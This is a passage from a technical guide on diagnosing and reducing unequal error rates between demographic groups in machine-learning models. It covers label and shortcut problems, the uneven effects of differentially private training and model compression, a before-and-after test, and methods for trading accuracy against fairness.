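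A low factor doesn't prove that the data or the model is sound. One experiment in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) used pictures of red and green digits. The researchers gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate models for the two colors had a large gap because the green digits' model learned from worse labels. A joint model had a much smaller gap, and so a factor below 1, because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones.

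The same work conflicts with Bell and Sagun's result on early stopping. In its mathematical model, a short training time gives a factor close to 1. Further training usually raises the factor if the model has more weights than training examples, and lowers it if it has fewer. The theory covers only linear models, and Bell and Sagun's result comes from one type of image network, so neither gives a general rule about when to stop. A team can instead save copies of its model during training and compare their gaps.

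The result also depends on how much of the model is separate for each group. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that models with separate internal features and separate classifiers were more accurate for the worst-served group than one shared model. When groups had separate classifiers but shared the features, the worst-served group did worse on a set of skin images. A team running the test should therefore train a completely separate model for each group.

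A quicker check needs no retraining. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of work by English language learners, subtracts the gap in the training labels from the gap in the model's predictions. Suppose human markers gave high scores to 50% of other students and 30% of English learners, while the model gives them to 55% and 25%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 30, an amplification of 10 points. The gap grows when the model wrongly raises more scores for one group and wrongly lowers more for the other. The check treats the markers' scores as correct, and it can miss a model that makes many mistakes about English learners if those mistakes cancel out.

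### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not reliably connected to the outcome. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model trained to find collapsed lungs may learn to detect drains instead. It will then tend to miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other documented shortcuts in medical images, including surgeons' marks on the skin, the hospital that took an X-ray and the make of an MRI scanner. Some shortcuts are invisible to people, such as the signs of a patient's sex and race that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease have used in scans.

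*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a simple linear model will favour a shortcut. Let β_c be the strength of the real feature, β_s the strength of the shortcut, and α the share of examples in which the shortcut points to the right answer. Learning favours the shortcut if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

The real feature always points to the right answer. The shortcut points to the right answer in a share α of the examples and to the wrong one in the rest, so its net influence is proportional to α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. Suppose the shortcut is 1.5 times as strong as the real feature. If it is right 90% of the time, its net influence is 1.2 times that of the real feature, and the model relies more on the shortcut. If it is right 80% of the time, its net influence is only 0.9 times that of the real feature, and the model relies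 more on the real feature. When the shortcut is right for 90% of people, the average loss can fall quickly while the model fails the other 10%.

A patient's age, sex or race can act as a shortcut too. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models to detect disease in chest X-rays. They then kept each model's internal features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict demographic characteristics. Models whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases the researchers highlight. The gaps between age groups reached 30%.

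This doesn't show that the models used the demographic information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers erase that information from the features and compare the gap before and after.

Yang and colleagues found that several methods for removing shortcuts narrowed the gaps on data from the original source with little loss of overall performance. These gains in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models with less demographic information in their features were often the fairest in new settings. A team that thinks it has removed a shortcut should therefore test the model on data from another site.

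More capable models can have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model that can diagnose many conditions with board-certified radiologists. The model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than the radiologists'. The difficulty of the images therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

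### Tuning and choosing the final model

Models with almost the same overall performance can have very different gaps between groups. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained a chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the random order in which it received the images. They measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. For each condition, the best and worst models differed in AUC by at most 0.023. But the gap in recall between male and female patients varied by as much as 23 percentage points between models, and the largest gap was 29 points.

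A team that picked the model with the highest AUC would have left the size of the gap largely to chance. Some of the variation in the gap may come from the cut-offs, which the researchers set separately for each model. They also included conditions with only slightly more than 50 test examples for each sex, so a model's small gap might be due to chance. The team should check its choice on new records.

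The measure that ranks the models can also determine which group does worse. Forde and colleagues discuss three hypothetical models for detecting skin cancer:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Y | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Z | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Most people in an earlier survey considered X the fairest, and the survey's researchers thought this was because it was the most accurate overall. If the models were for breast cancer, which is much more common in women, Y might be better because it is right for more women. That depends on whether its extra correct answers are cancers found or false alarms avoided, so the team would need to compare the models' recall for each sex. This argument rests on an example, because the experiment with 50 models did not test different ways of ranking them.

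Developers can also consider fairness when they tune a model's settings. In their survey *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) cite two studies in which tuning made models fairer without reducing accuracy. In one, regularisation had the most influence, and stronger regularisation gave fairer models. Bell and Sagun found that weight decay, a form of regularisation, made almost no difference, which suggests that the effect varies between models. Black, Naidu and colleagues found no tools for measuring how much such choices affect fairness, so a team has to train models with different settings and compare them.

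### An order for the checks

Trying alternative models without a suspected cause for the gap can take a long time. Black, Naidu and colleagues describe an investigation of the lender Upstart, whose model approved Black and white applicants at different rates. The investigators trained a new model for each of several combinations of features. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had updated its own.

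Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, take a more systematic approach, dividing each group's error into noise, model bias and variance. Noise is the Bayes error, which no model can avoid. Model bias arises because the chosen type of model cannot fit the group well, and variance comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. A difference in any of these can cause a gap, and each requires a different remedy.

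Their method assumes that the labels are sound, so a team should check the labels first. The checks can then go in this order:

1. **Labels.** Compare the groups on the ideal outcome at equal scores, as described earlier. If the label is at fault, the later checks will only show how well the model predicts the wrong thing.
2. **Amount of data.** Train the model on a quarter, half and all of the records, and plot each group's error on new people. If B's error is still falling steeply, B probably needs more records.
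3. **Weight in the average.** Keep the same records but count B's more heavily in the loss. If B's error on new people falls, the original weighting was part of the cause.
4. **Other training choices.** Compare separate and joint models, then change the training time, model size and random starting point one at a time.
5. **Shortcuts.** Compare people for whom a suspected shortcut gives the right answer with people for whom it gives the wrong one.
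6. **Features.** If the gap remains, look for information that would make B's outcomes easier to predict.

For the second check, Chen and colleagues fit a learning curve to each group:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ.

Here n is the number of training records from the group, α and β describe how the error falls as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 10%. The error is then 20% with 400 records and 15% with 1,600, and no amount of similar data would bring it below 10%. Estimates of δ are often inaccurate because most datasets are too small to show where the curve levels off, so the curve is more useful for predicting the benefit of the next few hundred records.

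The third check is necessary because adding records from B both gives the model more to learn from and increases B's share of the average. Changing only the weights separates these effects. If extra weight helps little but new records help a lot, the main problem is a shortage of data.

When the team compares two models on the same people, the noise is the same for both, so any difference between their gaps that is larger than the margin of error must come from the models. The fourth check is therefore useful even if nobody knows how predictable each group's outcomes are.

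If a gap survives all these changes, the available features may be less informative about one group. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing people into clusters of similar cases and finding the clusters with the largest gaps. In their study of intensive care, the accuracy of death predictions for cancer patients differed by as much as 20% between groups. A hospital could start by asking its doctors what they know about those patients that isn't in the records.

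## Checking the effects of privacy protection and model compression

Besides accuracy and fairness, a team may want a model that reveals little about the people in its training records, or one small enough to run on a phone. Changing a model to meet either goal usually makes it less accurate, and the loss can fall mainly on one group. The team can check for this by comparing each group's accuracy with and without the change.

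### How private training works

An attacker can sometimes work out from a model's outputs whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn this way. Consider two datasets that differ in one person's record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible models,

P(first dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(second dataset gives a model in S) + δ.

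A smaller ε means stronger protection. At an ε of 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, leaving aside δ, a tiny allowance for failure. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) uses an ε of 5 for most of its experiments, which raises the limit to about 148 times.

The usual method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each example, the computer calculates a gradient, a list showing how fast the penalty would change if each weight changed. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have long gradients, which call for large changes. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD works as follows:

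1. Draw a random batch and calculate each example's gradient.
2. Clip the gradients. Any that is longer than a chosen length, C, shrinks to C, and the rest stay as they are.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Adjust the weights, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Clipping limits how far one person's record can move the weights, and the noise obscures the movement that remains.

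If the clipping threshold C is 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 10 to 1 and leaves a gradient of length 1 unchanged. Suppose a batch contains 90 well-fitted examples from group A, each with a gradient of length 1 that would lower a certain weight, and 10 poorly fitted examples from group B, each with a gradient of length 10 that would raise it. Without clipping, B's total of 100 outweighs A's 90, so the weight rises slightly. With clipping, B's total is only 10, so the weight falls and the model fits B even worse. The added noise is equally strong for both groups, but it can obscure the combined effect of 10 clipped gradients more easily than that of 90.

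*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) gave the first evidence that, in practice, private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one test, a model was trained to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In another, a model classified tweets as positive or negative, and private training reduced accuracy more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000. The size of that second effect is hard to interpret because the researchers had to make the task easier by adding a telltale emoji to most of the tweets.

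One experiment examined the causes of the accuracy gap using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the number of 8s cut from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 99% accuracy on 2s and 97% on 8s. Private training, with an ε of about 6, reached 98% on 2s and 77% on 8s. Clipping gradients without adding noise gave 93% on 8s, and so did adding noise without clipping, so most of the loss came from combining the two. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

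Even this first study had exceptions. Reptiles were fairly rare in a set of nature photographs, but the private model still classified them well. A private model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts did better than the ordinary one for users with tiny vocabularies, because it mostly predicted very common words.

### Why some groups lose more accuracy

A group's size does not fully explain how much accuracy the group loses. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) repeats the digit experiment and adds two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, on which models predict income. The last column of the table shows the paper's proposed remedy, group-wise clipping.

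| Group | Records | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with DP-SGD (points) | Drop with group-wise clipping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0% | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9% | 68.1 | 4.3 |
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 4.7 | 0.9 |

In the Adult dataset, men lost more accuracy even though they were the larger group. In the Dutch dataset, the groups were almost the same size, and men lost more even though the ordinary model had been more accurate for them. DP-SGD models were slow to learn both the digit 8 and the men in both datasets. According to Xu and colleagues, these groups also had large gradients. A group can have large gradients because it is small or because its outcomes follow a more complicated pattern.

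Xu and colleagues also analysed a single training step, using a simpler kind of noise. If a group has b examples in the batch, the expected error in its average gradient is at most

(1/b) × [C/ε + total length removed by clipping],

where ε is the privacy budget for that step. The first term comes from the noise. Dividing by b makes it ten times as large for a group with 3 examples as for one with 30. The second term comes from clipping and is large for a group with long gradients, whatever its size.

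In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue that the main problem is that clipping changes the direction of the average gradient, as it did when it made the weight fall in the example above. If clipping only shortened the average, training would still head the right way, and a larger step size could compensate. They tested this on digits, again with few 8s and without adding noise. Accuracy was 99.0% on 2s and 93.5% on 8s when they removed only the errors in direction, and 96.8% and 84.1% when they removed only the errors in length.

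This is good evidence that direction matters more than length, but noise still has an effect. Esipova and colleagues expect the errors from noise to cancel out over many steps because they are random. But in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, adding noise to clipped gradients lowered accuracy on the 8s from 93% to 77%.

### Remedies for private training

The simplest remedy is to change C, but studies differ on whether to raise or lower it. When Xu and colleagues raised C from 1 to 5 in the digit experiment, the drop in accuracy on 8s shrank from 68.1 points to 11.0, and the drop on 2s shrank from 7.1 to 1.5. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy at a Price*, found that a lower C could help. In their experiments, the gap between groups grew as they added noise and then shrank again, because very noisy models did little better than guessing for any group. A lower C delayed the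 growth. On Adult, the gap began to widen at an ε of about 1 when C was 10, but only at about 0.1 when C was 1.

Xu and colleagues' formula suggests how both results could be right. Raising C by a small amount increases the noise term by 1/ε times that amount, and reduces the clipping term by that amount for each of the group's examples that is still clipped. The total falls only if the number of clipped examples in the group is greater than 1/ε. If three are clipped, a higher C helps at an ε of 0.5, where the threshold is two, and hurts at 0.1, where the threshold is ten. A team that needs strong privacy may therefore want tighter clipping than one that can accept a weaker guarantee.

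Group-wise clipping gives each group its own limit. At every step, the computer counts how many gradients in each group exceed a base length, C₀, and adds noise to the counts to protect privacy. The limit for group k is

C_k = C₀ × (1 + share of group k above C₀ / share of the whole batch above C₀).

Suppose 10% of group A's gradients and 60% of group B's are too long, and B makes up a tenth of the batch. Then 15% of all gradients are too long, so A's limit is about 1.7 × C₀ and B's is 5 × C₀. The noise has to be large enough for the higher limit, so A gets stronger privacy than B, with an ε about a third as large. The overall guarantee still holds for everyone.

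The method also requires the team to know everyone's group during training. A simpler method, counting small groups more heavily, worked badly. On the digits it equalised the drops at about 15 points each, twice the original drop for the 2s. On Adult it changed nothing because group size was not the cause.

Esipova and colleagues avoid the need for group labels by shrinking all gradients by the same factor. If C is 1 and no gradient is longer than 10, every gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length. In the earlier batch, B's total pull becomes 10 and A's becomes 9, so the weight still moves in the right direction. But all the gradients are now small compared with the noise. Their version adjusts the factor during training and clips the few gradients that are still too long.

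In the digit experiment, the model classified 84.3% of 8s correctly after ordinary training but only 26.3% after DP-SGD. Group-wise clipping raised this to 59.3%, and using the common factor raised it to 65.5%. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, private training reduced accuracy by 15.7 points for people with glasses and 9.3 points for people without. Using the common factor reduced these drops to 5.2 and 1.6 points.

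More recent work casts doubt on how reliable these remedies are. In 2023, De Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the gap arises mainly because researchers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets, trying up to 384 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, batch size and C. Tuning the private model directly often gave a better balance of performance and fairness than reusing the old settings, but it did not reliably remove the gap. The benefit of the common factor also depended on the settings. Results also varied with the measure used, and on the Adult dataset, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC.

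Trying many settings also reduces privacy, because the choice of the best one depends on the same people's records. A team should include this privacy loss in its total ε. Making a private model fairer may create another privacy risk, since Yang and colleagues cite evidence that fairness methods can make a model memorise more about members of small or complex groups.

### What compression removes

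Developers usually compress a model towards the end of training or after it. One method, pruning, removes weights, either one at a time or in whole layers. The simplest version removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a popular version, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives, measured on a sample of data, and removes the weights with the lowest products. A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 0.1 scores 0.05, so Wanda would remove it before a weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 2, which scores 0.2.

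Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory to roughly a quarter, but 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so the computer has to round each weight. A third technique, distillation, trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows approximate false positive rates, the share of people without blond hair whom the model labelled blond.

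| Group | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Younger people | 2.59% | 2.68% |
| Older people | 3.18% | 4.33% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, and they connect this with blond men making up only 0.85% of the training images. But women had a much higher rate to begin with, so the gap between men and women shrank slightly, from 3.2 points to 3.0. The result for age is clearer. Older people started with the higher rate and also had the larger increase, so the gap between age groups grew from 0.6 points to 1.6.

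*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) later found that image models can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased if developers choose a suitable pruning method and then train the model further. Removing more weights made the models more biased.

### Averages that hide a group's losses

The 2026 studies support Hooker and colleagues' point that an average can look good while a group does worse. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied a speech recognition system that passes the output of Whisper, a speech model, to a language model. They removed Whisper's top layers two at a time, and after each cut they retrained the component that connects the two models. Then they tested the system on 26,417 recordings from Fair-Speech, a collection in which speakers report their own ethnicity. The word error rate is the number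 of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Layers removed (of 32) | Everyone | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 20.6 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 |

The first cut seemed to be an improvement because the system became smaller and its overall error rate fell. But Black speakers were the only group whose error rate rose significantly. With smaller versions of Whisper, the overall error rate rose immediately, so a team would have noticed the problem. Kolluri and colleagues trained each system only once, so the steady widening of the gap is more convincing than the 0.9-point change at the first cut.

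A language model's overall bias score can hide changes in the same way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights. One of their tests, WinoBias, measures how often a model prefers an answer that fits a stereotype about men's or women's occupations. In one model, 3-bit quantisation raised the preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points on the examples about men and lowered it by about 4 on those about women, while the overall score hardly changed. Removing 15% of the same model's layers changed the two preferences by about +7 and −9 points.

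Wu and colleagues report even larger changes for single categories, but these are less certain. One model's preference for stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, with a 95% interval from −17 to +74.

Measures of general language ability are also a poor guide to bias after compression. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three language models 12,148 questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, so the correct response was always that the answer is unknown. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. The table compares the original models with versions that had half their weights removed using the Wanda pruning method.

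| Model | Rise in perplexity | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

A team that looked only at perplexity would have approved the one model that had become much more biased. When the pruning method Wanda removed 70% of the weights, all three models gave stereotyped answers about a third of the time or more.

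### When compression narrows a gap

The direction of the effect depends on the method and the model. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared several compression methods on eight Whisper models. Using Wanda to remove half the weights of the largest model raised the word error rate by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers, which more than doubled the gap between them. If each mistake takes five seconds to correct, the extra work for Black speakers rose from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech.

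In the smallest Whisper model, the same pruning method reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates, because it raised the error rate proportionally more for the group the model had served best. Quantisation, by contrast, was riskier for small models. Storing the smallest model's weights in 4 bits made it much more likely to get stuck repeating itself. This happened in 9.2% of recordings by speakers with a Hausa accent, up from 1.5%, and in 6.3% of those with a Yoruba accent, up from 1.2%. The largest model had no significant increase for any accent. Eight-bit quantisation was nearly harmless, with significant changes in only 7 of 427 comparisons.

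Distillation reduced the ratio between the worst- and best-served groups in 21 of 27 comparisons, but the smaller models were less accurate overall. The ratio can fall even if the worst-served group does not benefit. When Ginjala and colleagues quantised another small Whisper model, the error rate rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African ones. The ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.3, but the gap in percentage points grew slightly.

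The test data matter too. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, Kolluri and colleagues found that removing eight layers raised the error rate from 11.1% to 17.8% for US accents and from 15.8% to 24.8% for Indian and South Asian ones. The gap between the two groups grew from 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates stayed at about 1.4. The overall error rate rose as soon as any layers were removed.

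Researchers often explain these gaps by saying that compression removes what a model has learned about rare cases. Wanda might do this if its sample data provides little input to the weights that handle an uncommon accent. Ginjala and colleagues consider this plausible but could not test it directly. Wu and colleagues' results show that the explanation doesn't always hold. In one test of factual knowledge, compressed models kept a larger share of what they had known about obscure subjects than about famous ones, although the pattern was less consistent in a second test.

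### Whether retraining restores every group

Developers often retrain a compressed model to recover its accuracy. Kolluri and colleagues tried this with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. It lowered the overall error rate after every cut, and every group benefited. With eight layers removed, for example, the overall rate fell from 37.6% to 33.0%. But with ten layers removed, the rate fell by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and only 3.3 points for Black speakers.

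The retraining had the same weakness as the original training because it reduced the average error without taking groups into account. Even in the system with all its layers, LoRA raised the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' error rates from 1.99 to 2.20. The extra training in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* had a better outcome, so retraining can help, but a team has to measure its effect on each group.

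### A before-and-after test

The same test works for privacy and for compression:

1. Choose the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable drop for any group before looking at results.
2. Prepare the baseline and the exact version that people will use. For a privacy test, tune the two models separately, so that poor settings don't make privacy look more harmful than it is. For compression, start from the same trained weights.
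3. Run both versions on the same people, none of whom were in the training data. In each group, count those for whom the prediction went from right to wrong (r) and from wrong to right (w).
4. Calculate each group's drop in accuracy, (r − w)/n, where n is the number of people in the group. Compare the drops, and report each group's error rate before and after.
5. Repeat private training with different random noise to see how much the result varies.

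Using the same people in both tests makes the comparison more precise, because only changed predictions contribute to the uncertainty. The 95% margin for a group's drop is approximately

1.96 × √(r + w − (r − w)²/n) / n.

Suppose a team tests 1,600 people in group A and 400 in group B. In A, 48 predictions become wrong and 32 become right, so measured accuracy drops by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. In B, 30 become wrong and 14 become right, so measured accuracy drops by 4 points, with a margin of 3.2. B has probably lost accuracy. But the difference between the drops is 3 points, with a margin of 3.4, so the team needs to test more people before concluding that B lost more than A.

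If one group loses too much, the team can try a milder setting or another method and run the test again. For the Whisper models, 8-bit quantisation would be a sensible first alternative to pruning. The team should also check that the compression has a benefit. Rath and Maliakkal found that removing individual weights saved no storage or time on the Apple hardware they used, because the computer still stored and processed the zeros that replaced them.

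A team without group labels can look for the people whose predictions changed. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 ordinary networks and 30 pruned ones, then listed the photographs for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the ordinary networks'. With 95% of the weights removed, the list contained 5,057 photographs, and under-represented characteristics were unusually common among them. Someone who knows the subject can examine such a list for patterns, and the team can then collect group labels only for the cases on the list.

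## Weighting effectiveness against fairness

A team that has checked its labels, data and training choices may still find that narrowing the gap between groups reduces accuracy. The team can balance the two during training by penalising the gap, limiting it, or giving some groups or examples more weight. It can also train for accuracy alone and adjust the decisions afterwards. These methods can lead to different models even when the team has the same aim.

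### Drawing the frontier

The team should first find out what it can choose from. It trains many models with different designs and settings, measures each one's error and gap on validation records, and discards every model that another dominates. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use the standard definition: one model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Here are five models with invented figures:

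| Model | Error | Gap | Which models dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8% | 20 points | none |
| Q | 10.5% | 12 points | none |
| R | 12% | 0 points | none |
| S | 9% | 24 points | P |
| T | 12.5% | 12 points | Q and R |

P, Q and R form the frontier, so someone who cares only about error and the gap has no reason to choose S or T. Choosing among P, Q and R takes a judgement about how much the gap matters.

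A handful of models may not show the frontier accurately, because the gap can vary widely with the settings of a single method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 1,000 models on each of their main datasets, using 20 methods with 50 random settings each. With that many models, some will reach the frontier by luck, so the team should measure the models on the frontier again on new records.

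### Penalising the gap

The simplest method adds the gap to the error, multiplied by the fairness weight, λ:

total = error + λ × gap.

The team picks the model with the lowest total. In the two-model example from the first section, model 1 had an error of 8.5% and a gap of 35 points, and model 2 had an error of 10.5% and a gap of 5 points. Their totals are 8.5 + 35λ and 10.5 + 5λ, which are equal when λ is 1/15 (about 0.067). The team should choose model 1 if λ is lower than that and model 2 if it is higher. At that value, 15 points of gap count as much as one point of error, so a team that picks model 1 is treating a 15-point gap as less serious than one extra error per hundred people.

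Some researchers write the total as (1 − λ) × error + λ × gap. The ranking works the same way, but the tipping point becomes 0.0625, so a team should check which version a paper uses before reusing its numbers.

Training with a penalty minimises the loss plus λ times the gap, and the team repeats the training with different values of λ. The sum can include more objectives. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) combines prediction error, unfairness and a measure of how easily someone could infer a sensitive characteristic, each with its own weight.

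A value of λ can be interpreted only with its units. If the team chooses 0.067 for percentage points and then trains on cross-entropy, the same number will have a different effect.

Training also needs a smooth substitute for the gap in decisions. A tiny change to the model's weights usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the gap stays the same and there is no way to tell from it how to adjust the weights. Ekanayake and colleagues use the difference between the groups' average scores, which can hide a gap in the decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.9 and half scores 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects all of group A and only half of group B.

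A more basic problem is that a weighted sum can't select every model on the frontier. The totals for P, Q and R are 8 + 20λ, 10.5 + 12λ and 12. Q has a lower total than P only if λ is above 0.31, and a lower total than R only if λ is below 0.125, so no value of λ selects Q. The selected model changes from P to R at a λ of 0.2, where both have a total of 12 and Q has 12.9. A team could try hundreds of values and wrongly conclude that no model exists between P and R.

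Penalties can also produce models that are needlessly bad for particular groups. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained simple models on three samples of US employment data, with a penalty for treating similar people differently. As the penalty grew, the models moved well away from the Pareto frontier of loss for men and loss for women, so a different model could have served one sex better without serving the other worse.

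They propose weighting the groups' losses instead of penalising the gap. The computer minimises w_A × L_A + w_B × L_B, and an outer search finds the weights that give the best result on the team's chosen fairness measure. If both weights are positive, the solution is on the frontier of group losses, because any change that lowered one loss without raising the other would lower the sum. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and at least one is strictly convex, varying the weights covers essentially the whole frontier. On real datasets, this search improved the chosen fairness measure compared with equal weighting and with training for the worst-served group, without reducing accuracy on new data. It may still leave a gap that only a model off this frontier could close.

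### Limiting the gap

Instead of weighting the gap, a team can cap it, for example at 15 points, and choose the model with the lowest error among those within the cap. This rule excludes P and selects Q, which no weighted sum could select.

Randomising does better still on these two measures. If the team uses P for a random 75% of people and R for the rest, the average error is 9% and the gap is 15 points. With a 60/40 split, the gap is 12 points, the same as Q's, and the error is 9.6% rather than 10.5%. But two identical applicants can get different decisions by chance. Someone refused a loan might reasonably object to that, and a team that rules out lotteries has a good reason to choose Q.

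A constraint is harder to apply during training than to a finished list, because the computer needs a single number to minimise. The usual solution is a multiplier, a fairness weight that adjusts itself. After each round,

new λ = old λ + η × (gap − limit),

with λ never falling below zero and η a small step size. If the limit is 15, the gap is 20 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.05. Suppose the computer can choose only from P, Q and R. It starts with P, and λ climbs until it passes 0.2. The computer then switches to R, whose gap of zero lowers λ by 0.15, and so it returns to P. It ends up using P for three rounds out of every four, which is the 75/25 mixture.

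Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned this idea into a general procedure:

1. Write the fairness objective as limits. For equal selection rates, each group's rate must be within ε of the overall rate, and each limit gets its own multiplier.
2. Use the multipliers to calculate what each possible prediction would cost for each training example.
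3. Train an ordinary classifier to minimise the total cost.
4. Raise the multipliers on the limits it breaks, lower the others, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when neither a new classifier nor new multipliers would change the result much. The final system picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision.

As an example of step 2, suppose group B is 20% of the data and the model selects too few of its members. The penalty is normally 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The multipliers lower the penalty for predicting "yes" by 0.4 for group B and raise it by 0.1 for group A, so the adjustments cancel out over the whole dataset.

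| Example | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, label yes | −0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Group B, label no | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Group A, label yes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Group A, label no | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so the computer can train on the original labels and weight each example by the value in the last column. If the adjustment for group B were larger than 1, its "no" labels would become "yes" labels.

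The method works with any type of classifier that accepts such weights, and the finished system doesn't need a person's group as an input. It can handle equal selection rates and equalised odds, but not predictive parity or calibration, because those depend on whom the model flags. It has to train many classifiers, and in Cruz and Hardt's experiments it took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

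Teams that don't want a randomised system can try a grid of multiplier values and keep the single classifier they like best. If the requirement is equal selection rates across two groups, there is only one multiplier to vary. With four groups there are three, or six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too many to search.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, warns that the difference between two groups can be twice the limit the team enters. The method compares each group with the overall rate, so a limit of 5 points allows one group to be 5 points above that rate and another 5 points below. To keep the gap within 10 points, a team should enter 5.

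### Training for the worst-served group

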